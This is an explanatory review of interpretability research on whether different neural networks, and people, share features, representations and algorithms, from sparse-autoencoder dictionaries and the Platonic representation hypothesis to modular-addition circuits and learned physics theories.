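To find features in superposition, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. Anthropic's dictionaries described the model's state at each token with fewer than 300 features on average. Some of these features responded to a specific thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model read about it in English or another language.

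Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it, so 34 million doesn't measure how many features Claude had. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never became active in Anthropic's tests. But larger dictionaries tend to split one broad feature into several narrower ones that also make sense, and nobody has found a size at which this clearly stops. A dictionary of 34 million might be too large in some places and too small in others. The choice of size is one reason it is hard to say whether different networks have the same features.

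Some of the splitting may come from the method. A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, but some features form curves or surfaces. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. The circle spans two directions, but one coordinate, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. A sparse autoencoder could still describe it with seven features, one for each day.

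The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model represented the number of characters on the current line as a position along a curve that twists through several dimensions, like the dial. The dictionary split the curve into separate features, each active for a certain range of lengths. A larger dictionary could split it into more and shorter pieces, even though a single number is enough to locate any point on the curve. So a dictionary may have many more features than a representation has independent ways of varying.

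### Coarse similarity and the long tail

Most of these findings are compatible if a few wide directions account for broad differences and many narrow ones account for fine distinctions. The 1/n cloud has this shape. Suppose we keep only points that match on the first ten directions, as two dogs might match on everything that distinguishes animals from tools and food. The remaining 990 directions contain 61% of the original variance and all of the variance among the points we kept. Those points have a participation ratio of about 220, compared with 34 for the whole cloud, so we need more dimensions to tell things apart when they are more alike.

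This could explain why Hebart's larger data set added dimensions without improving overall accuracy, and why materials alone needed 36. It also fits the dictionaries, which have millions of features, each irrelevant to almost every sentence and contributing very little to the total variance. The results of Cheng and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it, because a nearest-neighbour estimate should in principle detect the tail. Either 10,000 passages were too few to reveal it, or many of the narrow directions don't vary independently.

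For an overseer, the narrow dimensions in the tail may matter more than the broad ones. Knowing that a harmless mole and an early melanoma are both body-related and brown doesn't help anyone tell them apart. If a system surpasses people at a task like this, it probably relies on fine distinctions that an odd-one-out task with random objects would hardly detect. Good agreement on 66 broad dimensions is therefore reassuring about everyday categories but is weak evidence about expert ones.

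### Why this doesn't settle how many ways concept systems can differ

All these counts describe how objects vary within one system's representation. The objection to Shah's guess was about how whole concept systems vary, and the number of dimensions can be very different in the two cases.

Suppose every system represents objects with two numbers, size and weight, and forms its concepts by drawing 100 straight borders across the plane. Each border takes two numbers to specify, one for its angle and one for its position, so if the borders can move independently, the space of concept systems has 200 dimensions. But systems whose representations all have 1,000 dimensions might differ only in how finely they draw distinctions. If one number specifies that, the space of concept systems has one dimension.

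Systems can also differ in which dimensions they use. Specifying which 66-dimensional subspace a network uses within a 4,096-dimensional space takes 66 × 4,030, or about 266,000, numbers. Training surely rules out almost all of the possible subspaces, but we can't work out from the number 66 how many remain. VGG-16's representations and people's had almost the same number of dimensions but differed in what they grouped with animals.

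To measure the space of concept systems, researchers would have to treat each system as a single point. They could take several hundred networks, trained on different data and in different ways, and record how similarly each network represents every pair of the 1,854 objects. Each network would then be a point with about 1.7 million coordinates, one for each pair. If the points lay near a curve or a sheet, that part of the space would be effectively low-dimensional. The colour studies did something like this for 111 languages, but Hebart, Du, Mahner and Guo did not do it for objects.

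The human data suggest that such a study would find real variety, even among people. When participants saw the same three objects again after 16 to 20 other sets, they made the same choice about 86% of the time. Other people's choices could predict a person's choice at most about 68% of the time. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, but Hebart and colleagues think that a model fitted to each person could capture much of the difference. The 66 dimensions describe the pooled choices of 12,340 people, and nobody yet knows how many numbers it would take to describe how those people differ.

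## Do different networks' representations become more alike as they improve?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured how similarly each pair of 78 image-processing networks represented the same 1,000 photographs. They then drew a map with each network as a point and similar networks close together. Networks that did well on many visual tasks formed a tight cluster, and the weaker ones were scattered around it. This suggests that networks become more alike as they improve, which researchers call representational convergence. If they do, the real world may have something like the ridge in the toy model. The map doesn't show how many dimensions the space of concept systems has, because Huh and colleagues chose to draw it in two.

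### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a network that learns from enough of either should arrive at much the same picture of it.

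The hypothesis is that strong networks all represent things in the same way, and that this shared way reflects the world rather than some habit of AI developers. The first part could be true without the second.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is task generality. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer of them are good at many tasks than at a few. Suppose each task rules out half of the candidates that passed all the earlier ones. Ten tasks would leave about one of 1,000 candidates, but about 10²⁷ of 10³⁰. So we can't infer from this argument how many good representations are left or how similar they are.

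The second is capacity. A small network may be unable to express the best representation and end up with one of many approximations, while larger networks are more likely to reach the best one. This assumes a single best representation exists, which is part of the disagreement. The third is simplicity bias. A large network could fit its data in a huge number of complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, of which there are fewer.

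Huh and colleagues also work out the mathematics for an idealised world. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together from random pairs. They show that the best such learner gives two things, a and b, a similarity of

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

plus a constant. Suppose a dog appears in 10% of scenes, a lead in 5% and both together in 2%. If dogs and leads were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5%. The ratio is 4, and the similarity is log 4, or about 1.39. A learner that only sees pictures and another that only reads descriptions would both arrive at 1.39, as long as every picture and every description records exactly what was there.

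Real pictures and descriptions leave different things out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a photograph can't easily show a belief in free speech. But the idea worked fairly well for colour. They counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately examined two language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both sources gave an arrangement of colours roughly like the one in human perception.

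Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this mathematics explains convergence in practice. How often two things occur together may differ between training sets. Also, a representation with about 4,000 coordinates can match the similarities among billions of items only if those similarities follow a much simpler pattern. Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence for such a pattern.

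### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether the same items are close together in both. For each item, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. They don't compare the representations number by number because one network might use 768 coordinates and the other 4,096, and the fifth coordinate of one doesn't correspond to the fifth coordinate of the other.

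Here is an example with five animals and k = 2.

| Animal | Nearest two in network A | Nearest two in network B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, trout | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, shark | 0.5 |
| Trout | shark, cat | shark, cat | 1 |
| Shark | trout, wolf | trout, wolf | 1 |

The score is 0.8, but random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each list names two of only four possible neighbours. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours listed and n is the number of items. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

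Huh and colleagues compared language models with image networks using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to the image networks and the captions to the language models, then checked whether pictures with similar representations had captions with similar representations. The match was closer for language models that were better at predicting text and for better image networks. Longer, more detailed captions also made it closer.

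But the score reached only 0.16. This is about 16 times the chance level, but it means more than eight of an item's ten neighbours were different on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

The result for image networks may also be partly due to design and training data rather than ability. Sixty-one of the 78 networks were versions of ResNet, an older design, and many of them had learned from artificial images. If these were mostly the weaker networks, the strong ones may resemble each other partly because they share a newer design and learned from real photographs.

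### How much of the agreement is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways that larger networks' representations can seem more alike when they aren't.

One is width, the number of coordinates in a layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. If two networks each assigned 4,096 random numbers to each of 1,024 items, their CKA would be about 0.8, even though their representations were unrelated. With 256 random numbers per item, it would be about 0.2. Width alone therefore raises CKA. The mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and n.

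The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of many chance results tends to be higher than the highest of a few. For example, the best of ten dice is usually a 6, while a single die averages 3.5.

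To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then reran the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to find a threshold that scores from unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is the fraction of the distance from this threshold to 1 that the real score covers. For example, if the threshold is 0.80 and the real score is 0.85, the corrected score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

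Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and an image network, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For another measure that depends on the overall shape of the representation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours and not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis. The overall arrangement may still converge to some extent, since the corrected correlation for CKA is above zero.

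### Which items are close, and how close

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on the exact similarities. Either change could explain the difference in results.

You and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole arrangement without comparing distances. For each network, they connected all 1,024 items using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. They then counted how many links each pair of networks shared. The overlap was greater than chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, much as the nearest-neighbour score did. Across the pairs, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968.

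They take this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the shortest road map always connects every item to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of its 1,023 roads are local, and the two scores were bound to be related. You and colleagues also accept that the map captures only one kind of overall structure.

Their test of distances is more informative. They kept the same neighbours and roads but gave each road less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. If one network makes a road 20% longer than the other does, the road keeps 83% of its weight at the most lenient setting, 16% at the next and almost nothing at the third. The real scores kept about 85%, 37% and 6%, so the networks agreed on these distances roughly but not precisely. More importantly, the scores rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues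 found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same attributes but give them different weights, which would make neighbours match better than distances. A dog shares attributes such as fur, four legs and sharp teeth with a wolf, but very few with a trout. A network that puts more weight on fur will place the dog and the wolf closer together than one that puts more weight on teeth, but both networks will place the dog nearer to the wolf than to the trout.

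To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to rewrite 30 sets of representations, from models of text, images or both, in terms of features. Two rewritten sets usually had more neighbours in common than the two originals, especially when one model had learned from text and the other from images. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that handled the same kind of data.

They also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so models would disagree about twice as much on a word that is four times rarer. Errors shrink in the same way when we average more examples, so more data might bring models together on rare words too. But for now they agree least about unusual things, which is probably where expert distinctions are. The largest model in the study had four billion parameters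 (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than leading systems have.

### Exchanging representations

If two networks represent things the same way, we should be able to translate one network's numbers into the other's. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues did this for models that turn text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Their paper, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, describes a translator that is given only a set of embeddings from each model, with no text common to both sets.

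The translator converts embeddings from both models into a shared space, and from there into either model's embedding space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as real. The translator also learns to recover the original embedding after translating it into the other model's space and back, and to keep the embeddings of similar texts similar. For the best pairs of models, translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The method could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to the right texts without an error.

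This could work only if the two clouds of embeddings have similar shapes, because the translator has nothing else to match them by. The result is stronger evidence of agreement than a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16. It doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, because they compared text with images, while Jha and colleagues mainly compared models that had all learned from human writing. A translator would help an overseer if people already understood one of the two models, but otherwise it would only convert one set of unfamiliar numbers into another.

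Some networks predict what will happen after an action, a task that depends less directly on human descriptions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied such networks in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and pushing an object. Each system had a ready-made image network, which stayed fixed, and a new predictor that learned how the scene would change. Six of the seven image networks were transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part, and the other was a ResNet, which builds up from small local patterns.

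At the start of training, the predictors were usually less alike than the image networks that fed them. Over ten rounds of training, most of the predictors with transformers became more alike, but the one with the ResNet did not become more like them. Similarity did not rise steadily when training continued for up to 50 rounds.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter in between. One combination reached its goal in 90% of maze trials and 62% of trials in a harder task with a wall. Another succeeded in 72% of maze trials but none of the wall trials. So predictors can sometimes use each other's representations, but success in an easy task doesn't show that they share everything a harder task requires. All the predictors had the same design and training goal, so this is weak evidence about what unrelated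 systems would learn.

### Do networks agree because people made their data?

Convergence might come less from the world than from what people put into the training data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains why the choice of data matters. If networks learn from the same data, the stronger ones may agree because they are better at picking up its quirks. Agreement between networks trained on different data is stronger evidence that convergence reflects the world, and agreement between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, is stronger still.

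But Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who has advised three of the four people behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while much of what we see is hard to put into words. Another researcher, Christopher Wolfram, warned that a result from one dataset might not hold for more unusual ones. Several later studies use the same 1,024 pictures, so they don't address this concern.

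Even unmatched text and images have a common source. In the example of the dog and the lead, both learners arrived at a similarity of 1.39 because of how often dogs and leads occurred together. On the internet, that rate depends on what people photograph and write about. If people record walks more often than naps, both learners will overestimate how often dogs are on leads and still agree with each other perfectly.

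The developers have a lot in common too. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on existing computer chips. Bangachev and colleagues found that one property associated with greater similarity between two models was the size of the smaller of their training sets. This fits the view that more data brings models closer to the truth, but larger collections of internet text and images are also more likely to overlap.

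Scientific models provide a better test, because much of their data comes from experiments and physical calculations. In 2025, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters, some as a diagram of bonds and others as the positions of its atoms. The models had similar representations of small molecules even when trained on different datasets. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, the more accurate ones had more similar representations. People's habits of photography and writing can't easily explain these similarities.

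Human choices still play a part, since scientists decide which molecules to study and describe them to the models in terms of elements and bonds. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that when they tested the models on structures very different from those in training, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Networks can therefore have similar representations because they have all learned something or because none of them has, and we can't tell which from a similarity score alone.

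Brains don't learn from internet data, so if they share the representation that networks converge on, that data can't be the whole explanation for the convergence. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner examined image networks with many designs and training goals. They scored each dimension of a network's representation by how well other networks could reproduce it and how well it matched brain activity in people looking at photographs. The dimensions that the networks shared also matched the brain best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

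This is good evidence against the idea that networks agree only because of their data or design. It also suggests that the shared part is small. A network has many more than ten dimensions, and the ones other networks lack were less likely to match the brain. The photographs also show the kinds of scene that interest people, because people took them. Whether networks match brains better as they grow is a separate question, though *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats it as a test of the same hypothesis.

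### Same neighbours, different concepts

Two networks could agree completely by these measures and still have different concepts. In the earlier example of eight hues in a circle, speakers of both languages can see exactly the same hues as neighbours, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score would be 1. But the two languages divide the circle in different places, so knowing a hue's name in one doesn't help you guess its name in the other. A concept needs a border, and a list of neighbours doesn't determine where that border is.

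We may also be wrong about what similar representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something inside a network becomes active when the network sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. This activity could represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "dog, or horse in bad light". If a second network responds to exactly the same pictures, we still don't know which of these the two networks represent. Landau and Keren argue that we would have to find out what the rest of the network uses the activity for.

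Most of these studies compare networks only with each other, so they don't show whether the shared concepts are human-like. Networks could all group animals by the texture of their fur and score as perfectly similar to each other, although people mostly group animals by shape. The image classifier VGG-16 matched people's judgements of similarity only moderately well. Chen and Bonner did include people, but matching the activity of a brain region isn't the same as sorting things the way people do.

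Similarity between networks also does not show that there is only one good concept system. If there were four equally good ones, but developers all used methods that led to the same one, the networks' representations would match and we would learn nothing about the other three. To find them, researchers would need to train networks in deliberately unusual ways and see whether any perform equally well with different representations.

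The maze task is a small example of this. The system with the ResNet reached its goal in 76% of trials, slightly more often than three of the systems with transformers (72% to 74%). Yet its representation was still the least like that of the best system. It did worst on the other four tasks, which fits the argument that a wider range of tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them.

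Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that must do well at many tasks. A system built for one purpose, such as predicting protein structure, might do better with shortcuts that are useful for nothing else. They add that such shortcuts may be necessary for further progress in some fields. If so, networks could become more alike as they approach human ability across many tasks and then diverge as they surpass it in particular ones. The language models in the 204 pairs came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families of 2022 and 2023, which are much too weak to test this.

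## Do different networks learn the same features and algorithms?

Similarity scores compare whole representations, so they can't show whether two networks contain the same parts. A network that recognises dogs by their eyes, snouts and fur might place most photographs near the same neighbours as one that recognises them by fur alone. To find out whether two networks work the same way, researchers have to compare individual features and the calculations that connect them.

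### Curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that different networks form similar features with similar connections between them, which they called universality. Their main example was a family of neurons, the simple units that make up each layer, in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. To check their understanding, the researchers rebuilt these curve detectors by setting the connection strengths by hand, and the copies behaved much like the originals.

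Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet. All four networks also had detectors for places where a fine pattern meets a coarse one, which seem to help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues hadn't expected these detectors, but found them simple once they understood their function. People can therefore understand this feature, even though few would have a concept for it.

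Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal" because they had compared only a couple of low-level features. They also warned that two neurons with similar activity may detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. Their results fit Ngo's guess that AI systems will share our low-level abstractions more readily than our high-level ones, but don't test it.

### Neurons that recur in language models

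Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made a more systematic comparison of five copies of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they looked for the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

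Only about 1.3% of the neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304) met this standard, compared with about 4.2% in the small version. The universal neurons usually had clear roles. For example, one was active in medical text, and another lowered the predicted probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

These conditions made matches easier to find, so networks with different designs or data would presumably share even fewer neurons. But they could still share many features. Suppose a network has eight neurons, and each tracks a different one of eight independent properties. A second network could spread every property equally over its own eight neurons without losing any information. No neuron in one network would then correlate above 1/√8, or about 0.35, with any neuron in the other.

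### One network, two lists of features

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons, so they seem a better way to compare networks. But first we need to know whether they find the same features each time they are trained on the same network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had dictionaries of 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose paired the features to maximize their average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other.

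Only 42% of the features were shared. With a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the features in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

The autoencoders were all trained on the same network, so differences between networks can't explain their disagreement. If someone trained one such autoencoder on each of two networks and 42% of the features matched, the networks might still be identical.

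Many features that appeared in only one dictionary had clear meanings. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in more dictionaries were easier to describe on average, but a single dictionary still leaves out some features that people could understand.

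How much the dictionaries differ depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies using that type with smaller dictionaries found that over 90% of features were shared. More data may help only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that even an autoencoder's behavior does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

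### Is "Einstein" a basic feature?

The disagreement would matter less if one dictionary were the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary is a complete list of features that can't be divided further.

Small dictionaries turned out to be incomplete. The researchers took features from a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 and added them one at a time to a 768-feature dictionary. If a feature made the smaller dictionary describe the network more accurately, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

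Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because many of their features can be divided. Leask and colleagues give the example of circles, squares and triangles that can each be red, green or blue. Six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any figure with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. Training penalises active features, so a large enough dictionary will tend to have a feature for "blue square" instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square". The two sets describe the figures equally well but have no features in common.

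To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions in one of their dictionaries. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones from a new dictionary of 2,304. The parts of the feature for "Einstein" included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

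But the parts captured only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so this list doesn't fully describe the "Einstein" feature. The parts may also depend on the size chosen for the second dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some sparse autoencoder features respond to several unrelated things and that some are redundant.

These results are only weak evidence against Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are discrete. We can't use a tool that produces different lists of features from the same network to determine whether a correct list exists, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one does. A person's concepts would be hard to list too, since someone who understands "blue square" also understands "blue" and "square".

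### Clocks and pizzas

On very small tasks, researchers can avoid this problem by working out a network's whole calculation. The best-studied example is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 7 + 8 is 3, just as eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7, and learns a list of coordinates for it. After training, these coordinates usually place the numbers around one or more circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) describes two ways of using a circle to add.

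The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds angles. If each step around the circle is 30 degrees, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is the position of 3. The network works with coordinates instead of angles, so 7 is (−0.87, −0.50) and 8 is (−0.50, −0.87). Standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum then give

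cosine: (−0.87 × −0.50) − (−0.50 × −0.87) = 0

sine: (−0.50 × −0.50) + (−0.87 × −0.87) = 1

with the last figure rounded. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, so the answer is 3.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68), which is inside the circle at 225 degrees. Other pairs that add up to 3 modulo 12, such as 1 + 2 and 4 + 11, have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line, and the lines are 15 degrees apart. The network finds the line closest to the midpoint, which amounts to dividing the circle into slices like a pizza.

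This method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. The signal is also much weaker for pairs that are nearly opposite. The midpoint of 2 and 7 is only 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge, compared with 0.97 for 7 and 8. The clock algorithm's signal is equally strong for every pair.

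Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart in networks trained with a modulus of 59. In one network, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were. When they isolated each of its main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network was right 33% of the time with only one circle and 91% of the time with three, because each circle arranged the numbers in a different order, so pairs that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

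Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates, which a transformer can do through attention, the part that combines information from different tokens. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which simpler networks can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention or the width of the network, the learned algorithm switched sharply between the two. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

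Most people would probably add 7 and 8 to get 15 and then subtract 12. Neither the clock algorithm nor the pizza algorithm works this way, so a network can go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy without using the ordinary human method. But people can understand both, as the examples show.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which solves a problem by combining the answers to several easier ones. Suppose the problem is to add 7 and 8 modulo 12. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is 3 because it is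 the only number on both lists.

The exact method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 has none, so the networks use approximate groups instead. Suppose one circle arranges the 12 numbers in the usual order, and some neurons are active when the answer is 2, 3 or 4. On a second circle, where each number is 150 degrees from the next, the neighbours of 3 are 10 and 8, so other neurons are active when the answer is 10, 3 or 8. Again, 3 is the only number in both groups.

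McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, including designs that produce clocks and pizzas. In most settings, they could replace the real neurons with idealised waves without reducing the network's accuracy. They also proved that the number of different circles a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Raising the modulus from 60 to 3,600 should therefore only about double the number of circles needed, and experiments with a wide range of moduli fitted this. But McCracken and colleagues don't know why one kind of single-layer network learned every possible circle, 29 of them for a modulus of 59, while others learned a handful.

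Any two correct algorithms look the same if we describe them loosely enough, for instance as "take two numbers and return the right answer". McCracken's description is more useful because it leads to predictions that could have failed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) suggests another shared description. Each of the two inputs is a position on a circle, so together they locate a point on the surface of a doughnut, and the answer is a position on a single circle. On this hypothesis, the clock, the pizza and related networks all approximate the same map from doughnut to circle, but break it into different steps. Once a network represents its inputs and outputs as positions on circles, though, this map is little more than the definition of modular addition, so it is more surprising that the networks all use circles.

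Whether the networks agree therefore depends on what we compare.

| What we compare | Do clock and pizza networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, on almost all sums |
| Arrangement of the numbers | Yes, around circles |
| Steps | No, one adds angles and the other averages points |
| Strength of the signal | No, only the pizza's depends on how far apart the inputs are |
| General strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

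Gurnee and colleagues similarly distinguish between networks that have the same outputs, the same steps, the same information or the same individual parts. An overseer may need to compare networks in more than one of these ways. The general strategy is enough to explain why both networks can add, but an overseer would need to know the individual steps to see that the pizza algorithm is unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

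### Which theory of motion?

Modular addition is a single task, so it can't show whether networks agree more as they learn to do more things. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, tested this with simulated physics. Each "AI scientist" is a network that predicts an object's acceleration from its position and velocity. For each physical system, such as a pendulum, the network learns a formula for a single quantity. It also learns one rule, shared by all the systems, for calculating acceleration from that quantity. The rule is a weighted sum of up to 172 terms.

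Physicists use two standard quantities for this purpose. The Hamiltonian is usually kinetic energy plus potential energy, and the Lagrangian is usually kinetic energy minus potential energy. If a weight on a spring has 8 units of kinetic energy and 2 of potential energy, its Hamiltonian is 10 and its Lagrangian is 6. A moment later, when all the energy is kinetic, both are 10. The Hamiltonian stays constant while the Lagrangian changes, but with the right rule, either quantity is enough to work out the motion.

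When the networks were trained on only a spring or a pendulum, over 90% learned something closer to the Hamiltonian. When Fu and colleagues added an object moving under gravity, a spring that obeys Einstein's theory of relativity, and two invented systems, most of the networks switched to something closer to the Lagrangian. The rules also became shorter. In one network, the number of important terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that each extra task rules out some representations. It also shows that the theory most networks learn at first may change as tasks are added.

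The networks agreed more than their formulas suggest. One network trained only on the spring used 42 important terms, although the acceleration is just minus the position in the units used. Most of the terms rose and fell together, so they amounted to nearly the same theory. An overseer who read the formula term by term could easily miss this.

The evidence for the Lagrangian is less clear than the switch implies. Fu and colleagues classified a network by whether its quantity added the two energies or subtracted one from the other, so every network had to count as either Hamiltonian or Lagrangian. They also checked how well the networks' terms could reproduce each theory. For a double pendulum, the fit was 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian, where 1 is perfect. For the relativistic spring, it was 0.9999 and 0.9995, which hardly separates them.

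The choice of inputs may also have favoured the Lagrangian. The networks received position and velocity, which the Lagrangian uses directly, while the Hamiltonian uses momentum in place of velocity. This matters little in the simplest systems, where momentum is proportional to velocity, but under relativity the two are no longer proportional. Networks given momentum instead might have kept the Hamiltonian. Fu and colleagues also designed the 172 terms with these two theories from human physics in mind, so a learner with more freedom might find neither.

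The order in which the networks learned the systems also mattered. Networks that started with the spring kept relying on terms that contain the position, even after they had learned about the other systems. When Fu and colleagues put the harder systems first, the networks relied more on other terms.

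## Do networks become more human-like as they become more capable?

Researchers can test Olah's curve. If weak networks rely on confused approximations and very strong ones on alien concepts, networks should become more human-like as they approach human ability and less so once they pass it. Most of the tests use image classifiers and measure ability by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Classifiers went from well below human accuracy to slightly above it in about a decade, so both the rise and the fall should be visible.

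Olah plotted how easy networks are to interpret, not how human-like they are. The two should rise and fall together only if people find human-like concepts the easiest to interpret.
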